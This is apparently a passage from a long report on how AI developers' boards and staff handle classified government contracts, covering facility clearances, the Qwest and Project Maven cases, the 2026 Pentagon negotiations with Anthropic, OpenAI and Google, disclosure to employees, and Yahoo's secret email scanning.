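Management needs a rule for deciding which demands go to the board. It could report routine demands for user records as a quarterly count, to the extent the law allows. It should bring a demand to the board within days if the demand may be unlawful, affects a model's release or safeguards, stops a line of research, or threatens a significant part of the company's revenue.

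### Facility clearances and exclusion resolutions

A company can't receive classified information until the government gives it a facility clearance, and it can't apply for one itself. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires an agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor the company, and prohibits the company from using the clearance in its advertising.

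Federal regulations (32 CFR Part 117) require three officers to hold clearances at the same level as the company's own: the senior management official, who is often the chief executive; the facility security officer, who supervises the protection of secrets; and the head of the insider threat program, which looks for employees who might leak or steal them. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The senior management official must "remain fully informed of the facility's classified operations" and can't pass that accountability to a subordinate.

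The government also considers everyone else who has direct or indirect authority over the company's management, which normally includes its directors. It can require each of them to get a clearance or let the board formally exclude them. An exclusion resolution names the director and declares that he or she does not need classified information, will not receive it, and "can be effectively and formally excluded" from it. A board can also exclude a director from Top Secret material alone, who can then still see Secret documents. The company sends the government a copy of the resolution.

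The resolution must also state that an excluded director's position would not enable him or her to "adversely affect the organization's policies or practices" in performing classified contracts. This is hard to reconcile with the duty of oversight, since directors who can cancel a contract plainly affect the company's policies. The best reading is probably that excluded directors may decide whether the company takes classified contracts and on what terms, but may not interfere with how cleared staff protect secrets or carry out the work. The company should settle the meaning with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared contractors, before the board adopts the resolution. Otherwise, disagreement about it may arise during a contract dispute.

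Directors who get clearances still have to show a need-to-know. For contractors, the rule defines this as needing the information for work "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program." Supervising the chief executive does not obviously meet that definition. For ordinary classified material, an authorized person at the company can decide whether a director has a need-to-know, but agencies themselves control access to their most sensitive programs. A developer should therefore ask the agency, before signing, to recognize board oversight as a reason for access.

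### A board of nine with three cleared directors

Suppose an intelligence agency offers a developer a three-year classified contract worth $180 million. The agency wants a version of the company's model that will help plan cyberattacks, which the public version refuses to do. Three of the board's nine directors hold Top Secret clearances: the chief executive and two independent directors (a retired judge and a former software executive). The agency accepts that all three need to know about the contract. The board has excluded the other six by resolution.

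A classified contract comes with a form that specifies which parts are secret. Here the form classifies the targets, the agency's methods and the model's results on the agency's tests. It does not classify the contract's existence, the agency's name or the price, though another contract's form might.

| Matter | The three cleared directors | The six excluded directors |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the contract | Full details | The agency's name, the contract's length and its general subject |
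| Money and staff | $180 million in revenue, $70 million in costs, 60 engineers | The same figures |
| Use of the model | The planned operations, as far as they need to know | "Cyber operations," or other words the agency has approved |
| Safeguards | The exact changes and the test results | That the contract needs an exception to the company's usage policy |
| Legal risk | The full opinion of a cleared lawyer | An unclassified opinion giving the conclusion and conditions |
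| Disagreement | Each director's reasons | That a cleared director objects, and how strongly |

The cleared directors meet first, in a secure room with a cleared outside lawyer, and the two independent directors spend part of the meeting without the chief executive. The lawyer then writes a two-page opinion for the whole board. Before the opinion leaves the room, the facility security officer checks it for classified details, with the agency's help if necessary. The lawyer might conclude that the contract is lawful as long as the agency uses the model only against foreign targets and the company can suspend service if the agency breaks that condition.

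All nine directors then vote. Six of them have never seen the secret plan, so the motion is about whether the company should spend up to $70 million, make an exception to its usage policy and require a new report from the cleared directors every six months. With everyone present, the motion normally needs five votes to pass, so the three cleared directors need at least two of the other six. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report or on an expert chosen with reasonable care. A director without clearance can therefore vote yes without seeing the plan. She can also vote no because she finds too little information in the report, and the six could defeat the contract by 6 to 3.

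When a director without clearance votes on a classified contract, the cleared directors may know a fact that would have changed her mind and be unable to tell her. A board that finds this unacceptable can delegate the decision to a committee of the cleared directors, but the full board should keep control of the budget and the power to end the contract.

The arrangement fails if the chief executive is the only cleared director. The other eight then depend on him for information, even though he negotiated the contract and may earn a bonus from it, and they cannot tell whether he has left out a risk. If the company's lawyers have no clearances either, their opinion rests on his summary of the facts.

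Yet this arrangement can satisfy the federal rules. The three officers who must hold clearances can all be managers, and the senior management official appoints the other two. The rules are meant to protect secrets, and they don't require most American-owned companies to have a cleared independent director. The eight directors can still refuse to approve the contract until the agency sponsors an independent director and a lawyer for clearances. The government can grant temporary clearances while it finishes its investigations, so this can take less time than the full process.

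### Boards with foreign owners

The government asks more of a board when a foreign investor could influence the company. If the investor has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution denying it access to classified information may be enough. An investor entitled to a board seat but lacking control may need a security control agreement, which puts at least one American with a security clearance on the board as an outside director. An investor with effective control can keep minority representation on the board under a special security agreement.

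A proxy agreement is stricter. The foreign owner gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens, who join the board and run the company independently. The owner may keep a veto over a few matters, such as a merger or bankruptcy filing. Each of these agreements also requires a permanent government security committee of cleared directors. Its chair reports to the government every year on whether the company has kept to the terms.

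When Verstein (2018) studied boards of this kind in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, about 400 companies had them, including the US operations of BAE, Rolls-Royce and Siemens. He found reason to think that the arrangements cause costly inefficiencies and have a mixed record on security. AI developers may encounter these rules because they raise money abroad. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar, for example, have invested in Anthropic. A small stake doesn't by itself trigger the stricter measures, because the government considers whether the investor can direct the company's decisions.

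A government security committee is an imperfect model for a developer that wants its directors to question management. The committee's main job is to keep secrets from a foreign owner, and it can do that well without asking whether a contract is wise.

### Qwest and Joseph Nacchio

Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, cited secret knowledge in his defense against insider trading charges. According to court papers described in *Documents* (Burnett and Smith, 2007), he went to NSA headquarters on February 27, 2001, to discuss a $100 million project. *Wiretap request sought pre-9/11* (Nakashima and Eggen) puts the contract at $200 million. Nacchio said the agency made another request, which he refused because he believed it was illegal. The government blacked out the nature of that request throughout the papers. In July the NSA gave the contract to other companies,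 and Nacchio alleged that this was retaliation.

Nacchio had hoped for other secret work, including a $2 billion private network for the government. One important meeting with an official took place at the ranch of Qwest's founder. Robin Szeliga, a senior finance executive, could not attend, presumably because she had no security clearance. She was among those warning him that Qwest might miss its revenue target.

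Qwest had told investors to expect at least $21.3 billion in revenue for 2001, and its analysts had warned that revenue could fall $900 million short. Between April 26 and May 15, Nacchio sold 1,255,000 shares for $37 to $42 each. In September he cut the forecast by $1 billion, and by September 21 the shares had fallen 60 percent from their January level. A Denver jury convicted him in 2007 on 19 counts of insider trading and acquitted him on 23. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $19 million and ordered him to forfeit $52 million.

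Nacchio's lawyers wanted to argue that the classified contracts gave him good reason for optimism, but the trial judge ruled the issue irrelevant. Nacchio did not testify. Boulder Weekly's *Nacchio's trial, defense and conviction* reports that his lawyers considered cross-examination too risky and that the judge would not have let him describe the alleged retaliation.

A federal appeals court agreed that classified information could not clear former Qwest CEO Joseph Nacchio of insider trading. Judge McConnell explained in *United States v. Nacchio* (2008) that an insider who has important information he can't disclose must stop trading. If he trades on the net effect of good and bad secrets, "he has violated the law in two respects, not none." The court still ordered a new trial, because an expert witness had been excluded. A larger panel of the same court reinstated the convictions in February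 2009, according to the government's Supreme Court brief by Kagan, Breuer and colleagues in *Nacchio v. United States*. That panel reheard only the dispute about the expert, so McConnell's ruling on classified information stood. JURIST's *Tenth Circuit rules ex-Qwest CEO Nacchio improperly sentenced* (2009) reported that the appeals court later found the trial judge had miscalculated the sentence. Nacchio's term was reduced to five years and ten months.

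The courts did not decide whether the NSA had retaliated against Qwest. USA Today had reported that the agency warned Qwest that refusing could hurt its chances of winning classified contracts, according to Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*. But prosecutors produced a document showing that Qwest was one of more than a dozen suppliers to the group that won the NSA contract, so it had not lost all the work. According to emptywheel's *Update on the Government's Response to Nacchio* (2007), a post on a national security blog, it was unclear whether Qwest lost the contract because it refused, but there was no dispute that the NSA had asked for something Qwest's general counsel judged illegal.

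Even the subject of the February meeting is uncertain. James Payne, a Qwest executive, said in July 2006 that it was not about big contracts, then said in October that it was. An email he wrote at the time supports his later account, according to emptywheel's *The Prosecutors' Response to Nacchio*. One of Nacchio's lawyers said in 2006 that the NSA asked for customers' phone records in the fall of 2001. Another would not tell Nakashima and Eggen whether the February request concerned the same program.

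Under the ruling, directors may lawfully hold shares even if a classified contract has not been disclosed, but they may not trade while they know of one that investors would consider important. Qwest required its general counsel to confirm that an officer had no such information before approving a plan to sell stock. That check works only if the lawyer knows about the classified contracts. A company should give a lawyer with a security clearance the power to block trades by officers and directors without giving them a reason.

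The company should also seek a clearance for someone in finance. Otherwise the chief executive may be the only person who can weigh secret revenue against a pessimistic forecast, despite having made a competing, more optimistic one.

Less is public about what Qwest's other directors knew. They might have needed only one sentence to do their job: "The NSA has asked for something our general counsel considers unlawful, and refusing may cost us a $100 million contract." If the agency had agreed that this sentence was unclassified, the directors could have discussed the refusal and the revenue forecast without learning how the program worked.

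### The governance bodies of AI developers

Some AI developers have added overseers beyond the usual board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who elect some of its directors. According to Anthropic's 2023 description, the trust also receives advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release. Under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee's chair may attend meetings of the for-profit company's board and receive the information that board gets about safety.

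These rights cover company information, and no charter, trust agreement or settlement with a state can extend them to classified information. Past government service does not guarantee access either. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in 2024, but having run the agency does not entitle him to learn about its new programs.

The rules on exclusion might also apply to Anthropic's trustees, since they elect directors and so arguably have indirect authority over the company's management. The government could then require the trustees either to get clearances or to accept formal exclusion. They could still choose directors without seeing secrets, but they would need enough unclassified information to judge whether those directors were overseeing the classified work.

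OpenAI's committee would have a harder time because it has to judge particular models. If an agency used a version with fewer safeguards and classified the test results, uncleared members could not rely on tests of the public version. But they could insist that cleared safety researchers test the agency's version and tell the committee whether it met an agreed standard.

Directors should also check which legal entity signed the contract. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, a subsidiary of OpenAI. The government considers a parent and its subsidiary separately for facility clearances, so a subsidiary can hold secrets that the parent's directors are not allowed to see. Those directors still have to oversee the risks the subsidiary creates for the whole company.

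### Whether to have a standing cleared committee

A developer could set up a permanent committee of cleared directors instead of looking for suitable people whenever a classified matter arises. Clearances can take months, and agencies begin the process only when someone needs access, so a board that waits for a troubling contract may have to decide without an independent director who can read it. A permanent committee could also notice patterns across contracts. If three agencies had each obtained a small exception to the same safeguard, members with access to all three contracts could see that the exceptions together were removing it.

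But such a committee divides the board, and the excluded directors may stop asking questions about work they assume their colleagues have checked. The government also gains influence over who serves, because it can grant or withdraw clearances and normally grants them only to US citizens. Many candidates who already hold clearances are former military and intelligence officials, who may sympathize with the agency. Verstein warned of a "cozy relationship" between the government and contractors whose boards it helps shape.

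Liability may also discourage good candidates. Under the Boeing ruling, a warning sign counts against directors only if they actually saw it. Excluding the six uncleared members of the nine-person board would therefore protect them from many claims. The three cleared members would still be exposed to those claims, and they might not be able to use classified evidence freely in their defense.

A permanent committee is still worth having for a developer whose continuing classified contracts matter to its business or safety policies. It would do little for a company that receives only national security letters and informal requests, because a clearance doesn't affect who may know about either.

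At least two of the committee's members should be independent, and at least one should never have worked for the agencies it deals with. The committee needs its own security-cleared lawyer and the power to pause a project. It should give the full board an unclassified report every quarter, even if all it can report is that members reviewed four projects and objected to none. A member who believes a project is unlawful should be free to tell the other directors, "I recommend that we stop, and I can't explain why in this room." They would have to decide how far to trust her judgment, so the full board, not the chief executive, should choose the committee's members.

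## Telling staff about classified contracts

After a board approves a classified contract, executives must decide what to tell the staff whose work goes into it, most of whom have no security clearance. Developers often sell the military a version of the same model they sell to everyone else, so a researcher who improves that model has helped build the military's version too, even if she has never heard of the contract.

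### What the secrecy usually covers

Agencies usually classify the missions they use a model for, the data they feed into it, its answers and its scores on their own tests. They often leave the contract's existence, the permitted uses and the general design of the safeguards unclassified. Under the federal rules for cleared contractors (32 CFR Part 117), a company may generally announce that it has received a classified contract and describe the subject in broad terms, unless the subject is itself classified or the agency has forbidden the announcement. It can usually give the price too. It needs the agency's approval before making other unclassified details public. Anything a company tells several thousand employees may soon reach a reporter, so it makes sense to get that approval before telling staff as well.

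The Pentagon has been fairly open about some of its AI contracts. On May 1, 2026, it named seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, that would supply AI to its classified networks, according to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, about deals that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025. Officials released the price and general purposes but blacked out descriptions of items they added later, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. A company can't waive the government's secrecy, but it can choose to reveal its own business information.

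| Part of the contract | Usual position | What became public about the Pentagon's AI contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Missions, data and the model's answers | Classified | Broad categories, such as intelligence analysis and cyber operations |
| Existence, parties and price | Often unclassified | The companies' names and a ceiling of $200 million each for the 2025 deals |
| Permitted uses | Often unclassified | "Lawful use" clauses, which OpenAI published and reporters obtained in Google's case |
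| Safeguards | General design often unclassified, technical details often secret | OpenAI's outline of its safeguards, but not a "System Oversight" section that officials blacked out |
| Where staff may work | Depends on the place and task | A clause that lets OpenAI engineers work in combatant commands |

A company that tells its staff nothing about permitted uses has usually either chosen to stay silent or never asked the agency whether it could tell them.

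### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that The Intercept (2018) described as an attempt to conceal Google's role. The people doing the work knew about it, and the general who ran the program met 50 of them that October. Most other employees learned of the contract about five months after it was signed, when details appeared on an internal mailing list, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

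Google told Conger and Cameron that the project used unclassified data, so classification doesn't explain the delay. Emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) suggest that executives were mainly worried about publicity. The terms barred press releases unless both sides agreed, and the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, called the subject "red meat to the media." Aileen Black, who worked in defense sales, warned that the news "will eventually get out" and asked whether Google should release it on its own terms, which Google never did.

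Staff also learned the size of the deal from leaks. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told them it was worth "only" $9 million. The leaked emails put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and projected that the program would grow to $250 million a year.

Several thousand employees signed a letter against the project and about a dozen resigned. In April 2018 Greene told staff she was sorry Google had signed the contract before it had ethical guidelines (Fortune, 2018). On June 1 she announced that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google then published principles that ruled out building weapons, and it set up internal review programs (The Intercept, 2019).

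Google's managers also seem to have concluded that staff could organize too easily. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles.

### Anthropic publishes the Pentagon's demands

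In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move the companies' prototypes onto classified networks under contracts that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. On February 26, after weeks of press coverage of the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive published his own account, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Anthropic from their systems, label it a supply chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of its safeguards. He also said the military used Claude for work such as operational planning and cyber operations, but he didn't mention any particular mission.

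How much Anthropic's staff knew during the months of negotiation isn't public. After February 26 they had at least the public account. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on X that he would label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about the state of the talks. Formal notice came on March 4, according to *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (Rosen, 2026).

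News of Anthropic's position also helped employees at rival companies. By the evening of February 26, more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* quotes their complaint that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand." Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* describes a later brief from dozens of scientists at the two companies backing Anthropic's lawsuit.

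Anthropic kept its exceptions and lost its Pentagon work, although a federal judge overturned the supply chain designation in August. The company deserves credit for publishing threats from a powerful customer, but announcing a refusal that many of its employees would admire is easier than announcing a concession. It also didn't publish the contract itself. The public got the 2025 papers only because The Intercept sued for them.

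### OpenAI signs, explains and amends

OpenAI's staff heard about the company's deal a few hours before the public did. Altman told a company-wide meeting on the afternoon of Friday, February 27, that an agreement was emerging, and he announced the deal on X that evening. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), which draws on a summary of the meeting, reports that Altman said OpenAI would control its own "safety stack" (the filters, policies and human checks around a model) and that the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract.

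The next day OpenAI published several of the contract's clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), so readers could compare them with Altman's promises. One of OpenAI's stated limits was that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons, but the clause forbade this only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," leaving a gap where no such rule applied. OpenAI answered that it would run the models only in the cloud, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself.

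Reaction inside OpenAI was mixed. A current employee told CNN, in a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but felt the company had rushed the contract. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. He also said he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds.

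By Monday, March 2, Altman had conceded in a memo that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." OpenAI published new wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the new wording significantly better on surveillance but pointed out that it didn't address autonomous weapons. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. On Tuesday, Altman told staff at another meeting that operational decisions belonged to the government, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

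Some employees wanted more than excerpts. Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyze the new language. Others proposed that outside lawyers read the whole contract and report to concerned staff. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, told a questioner on X that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language," according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

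The papers released in September strengthened the request for outside lawyers. In its February post, OpenAI had mentioned cleared engineers working alongside the government. The amended contract allowed the company to send them to combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. An engineer would want to know that before volunteering.

Another document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft that it had rejected. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but checking this would have taken someone with access to every signed version, such as a lawyer, rather than an employee who had seen only excerpts.

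### Google signs a classified agreement

Google's staff knew from press reports that their company was negotiating. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that senior managers told him throughout March that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" contract. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, referred it to senior policy staff. Turner says he never got an assessment.

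On April 27 more than 600 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About 20 directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The signatories argued that Google's own representatives could not know how the military used the company's models on classified networks, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) that Google signed it at 4 p.m. that day.

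Turner learned of it at 11:45 that night from a group chat. Other employees shared news stories, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The closest thing to an announcement was a note in that day's internal newsletter. In it, Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, endorsed a "consensus" on lawful uses of AI but didn't mention a contract. Google confirmed the deal to Bloomberg on April 28. Yet about a week after the signing, a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal.

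Staff learned the terms from reporters too. The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons that humans don't adequately control. It also describes these as uses the AI is "not intended for." Bullock argued that "should not" creates no enforceable duty. The contract also gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions and requires the company to adjust its safety filters when the government asks. By contrast, OpenAI's published terms left OpenAI in control of its filters.

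About 1,000 people eventually signed the letter, but the protest didn't change the agreement. Turner left. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts. More DeepMind staff left in the autumn, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). On November 12, two unions asked a British arbitration body to trigger a union ballot covering roughly 1,000 DeepMind staff. In Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a Google spokesperson says the company has listened to supporters and opponents of a union and acted in good faith.

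Since Maven, layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power, competitors had accepted similar terms, and Google had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

### Whether developers owe their staff candor

Employees rarely have a legal right to hear about a contract, so the case for telling them is mostly moral. One argument is that people share some responsibility for harm they knowingly help to cause, and a company that hides a contract denies them the chance to withdraw. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who left DeepMind in October, told Biddle that she could not go on working for a company that was going to help kill people (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026).

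This argument is strongest for people close to the harm, but the 50 engineers on Maven already knew what they were building. The thousands who protested had contributed much less to it. By 2026 many researchers were closer to the harm, because the military was using the general model they had improved. Even so, one person's contribution to any single operation is small and hard to trace.

Knowing a contract's terms also doesn't show anyone what the military did with the model. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he didn't know. Some of Google's protesters concluded that only refusing all classified work would be enough. Disclosing the terms won't satisfy them, but it lets them decide whether to stay.

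The better argument is that people should be able to choose their work knowing the main facts, however small their contribution. Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 and first worked on electrical grids. Google publicly dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, but managers spent the following spring telling worried staff that the company would refuse. Those assurances make it less convincing for Google to argue that nobody should have been surprised.

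Developers may also make better contracts if their researchers see the terms, because researchers know where a model fails and how easily someone can get around a filter. OpenAI changed its surveillance clause within three days of publishing excerpts, but outside critics pressed as hard as employees did. Turner's proposal is weaker evidence because, although the legal experts he consulted thought it was sound, nobody tested it in a negotiation.

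OpenAI's meetings didn't prevent a revolt, but they gave employees something specific to dispute, and managers had to answer. Google's silence did more damage to employees' trust because it followed assurances. An employee who hears "we won't sign" in March and reads in April that the company has signed will reasonably doubt its next promise, including one about safety.

Executives have serious objections to telling staff, and the most practical is that staff leak. Fortune got a summary of OpenAI's meeting the same day. But Google said nothing, and reporters still had its contract terms by the next morning. Maven also leaked. These cases can't show that silence always fails, because contracts that nobody leaked are missing from the record. They suggest, though, that a company should plan for disclosure when hundreds of employees object. If the notice to staff contains only unclassified facts,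 a leak may embarrass the company or weaken its bargaining position, but it shouldn't endanger a mission.

Another reply is that elected governments, not engineers, should control national defense. Amodei accepts this, as does Altman, and wrote in his February statement that the department makes military decisions. This is a good reason not to let employees choose targets, but it has little to do with whether they may read the terms their employer accepted. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that contract negotiators, not legislatures, were settling the most important questions about military AI. Common Cause's *Congressional Oversight Letter re DOD AI* (2026) argues that adapting the law to new technology is Congress's job. Keeping a contract from staff doesn't give elected legislators more say in it.

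Customers are also entitled to some confidentiality. Like a hospital or bank, the Pentagon can expect a supplier not to share prices, technical plans and negotiating positions with its whole staff. In these cases, though, the customer was often willing to be named. The Pentagon let Google decide whether to discuss its own part in Maven, and in 2026 the Pentagon itself announced Google's classified agreement four days after the signing.

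Executives probably worry most that informed staff will try to veto the work. Maven shows that staff sometimes succeed. Because of Maven, some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google in March 2026, fearing that it would back out again, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. A vocal group also may not represent everyone. When Axios counted, only about 160 Google employees had signed the February letter, and Google's parent employed nearly 200,000 people. But although staff who know about a contract can argue or resign, management still makes the decision. OpenAI and Google both kept their 2026 contracts despite protests.

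On balance, a developer owes its staff an accurate account of what it has agreed to let an agency do, but not of what the agency then does. This duty is strongest at a company that recruited people by promising not to build weapons, and weaker at one that tells every recruit it builds them.

### What a developer can offer, and what it costs

The company can tell staff before it signs. OpenAI gave a few hours' notice, which was too little time for anyone to read a clause and object to it. A week would be more useful, and Google probably had the time. According to Turner, the Pentagon had given contractors until July 8 to accept the new terms, about ten weeks after Google signed. The drawback of early notice is that rivals may learn the company's position and protesters can organize before it signs. If the agency objects to notice of a particular contract, executives can still tell staff that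 the company is open to classified work and say which limits it will insist on.

Publishing a summary of the terms takes little effort and reaches everyone, including employees who would never ask, but the company controls what the summary says. Quoting the clauses in full helps because readers can see whether the wording is "will not" or "should not." Even exact quotations can mislead if another clause weakens them, a possibility Bullock raised about OpenAI's excerpts. A published summary also binds the company politically, which makes it more valuable to employees and gives executives good reason to dislike it.

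To deal with the missing clauses, the company could pay an independent lawyer, with a clearance if necessary, to read the contract and every amendment and answer a few fixed questions in writing. The lawyer would say whether the published clauses are complete and still in force, whether anything else in the contract weakens them, and whether the agency can change the safeguards without the company's consent. Staff should help choose both the lawyer and the questions.

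This costs money and takes perhaps a week or two, and the agency has to agree to give the lawyer access. Employees may also dislike an answer such as "yes, but I can't tell you how." The company should commission a separate statement for staff instead of circulating its own lawyers' advice, because advice shared with thousands of people could lose its legal confidentiality.

Turner proposed a more permanent version. A seven-member review body, with two seats for the cloud business that sells the contracts, would advise executives privately and could delay a deal by up to ten days. Executives would still make the final decision, but all AI employees would learn of any override from a yearly report. The drawback is that they might not find out until many months after the contract began.

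A right to decline assignments protects people from working directly on a contract they oppose. A company can easily grant it to the team that adapts a model for an agency, but extending it to work on the underlying general model is nearly impossible, because a researcher who makes the public version better at planning also improves the military version. The company should admit this. If every skeptic declines, the project loses the people most likely to notice a problem, including some of the cleared safety researchers who are meant to monitor classified use. The company can reduce that loss by letting people join as reviewers without building anything. It should record refusals outside performance files, since legal protection for objectors may be narrow.

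Finally, the company can tell staff that it can't describe some of the work. This has almost no downside and is honest if executives say it only about the parts they can't disclose. If they say it about the whole contract, they are hiding facts they could have shared, and employees will have good reason to doubt them next time.

### How to word the notice

The writer should start from the form that lists which parts of the contract are secret, draft the notice from the unclassified parts, and have the facility security officer and the agency check it. For an imaginary contract, the result might read:

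> On Thursday we expect to sign a contract that lets the Defense Department use our models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract states that the department does not intend to use them for domestic surveillance, but it does not prohibit that use. We must adjust our safety filters if the department asks. We will not know about most missions, and we cannot describe the others. You may decline to join the project team, but your other work may still contribute to the project because the department will use our general models. Some roles are open only to US citizens.

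The second sentence matters most, and executives will want to soften it. "We have agreed that our models are not for domestic surveillance" would be close to the contract's wording, but most readers would take it to mean a ban that doesn't exist. The notice should separate what the contract forbids, what the company's filters block and what officials have merely said they intend. It should also make clear whether the company is required to keep anything secret or has chosen to, and tell foreign staff if they are excluded because of the deemed-export rule.

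A true statement can still mislead by what it leaves out. Walker's newsletter note may have been entirely accurate, but an employee could read it on the day Google signed and have no idea that anything had happened. One test is whether an ordinary reader will come away believing something that the executives who approved the text know to be false. If so, the executives should add the missing fact or drop the sentence.

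Officials may classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something secret. For example, a notice that names an agency may be harmless alone, but could reveal a secret when read alongside a job advertisement for Arabic speakers and an office calendar showing trips to a particular base. The security officer should therefore check each new notice against what the company has already published.

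Regular denials cause trouble too. If managers tell staff every quarter that none of the company's contracts involve cyberattacks, staff will infer that one does when the managers stop saying so. It is safer never to start making such denials. A manager asked about this at a meeting can answer, "I don't discuss particular missions, and I'd say the same if there were none."

Contracts can change within days, as OpenAI's did, so the company should date its notice. Before signing, it should also agree with the agency on a sentence it may use if a later change is secret, such as "Please stop relying on our March description of the safeguards." If the agency refuses, staff could be left relying on a description that has become false, so the company shouldn't describe the safeguards at all and should tell staff that it can't promise to keep a description accurate.

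## Keeping safety and security review working under secrecy

Most employees can do their jobs without knowing the secret parts of a contract, but safety and security reviewers often can't, because they have to know what the company has authorized. If executives don't tell reviewers about a secret exception, the reviewers may mistake it for an attack, as Yahoo's security team did.

### Yahoo's email scanning

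In 2015 the Justice Department obtained a secret court order requiring Yahoo to search incoming email for a digital "signature," a piece of code distinctive to one foreign group's messages. The New York Times' *Yahoo Said to Have Aided U.S. Email Surveillance by Adapting Spam Filter* (2016) reports that investigators knew the group's agents used Yahoo's email but not which accounts. Yahoo, which could not disclose the order, therefore scanned every incoming message and kept copies of the matches for the FBI.

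Few people took part, according to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016), which revealed the scanning. The demand reached Yahoo's legal team as a classified directive. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to obey, partly because they expected to lose a challenge, as Yahoo had in 2008. Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell then asked the email engineers, without involving the security team, to write a program that would copy the messages and store them for remote collection.

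The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation. Motherboard, a technology news site, reported that the team came across it during a checkup and took it for a rootkit, malware that hides deep in a system and gives hackers almost unlimited access. The team opened a high-severity ticket, as it would for any intrusion. The email engineers would normally have had 24 to 48 hours to fix such a problem or explain why they didn't need to, according to a former employee in The Intercept's *Government Spy Program Could Have Given a Hacker Access to All Email* (2016), but an honest explanation would have revealed the order.

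Instead, the ticket disappeared. The former employee searched for it and assumed someone had deleted it. Motherboard's source said that Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer, spoke to management after learning that Yahoo had installed the program on purpose, and that the company closed the ticket before most of the team found out. Some members learned this months after the installation, when they could no longer change the program.

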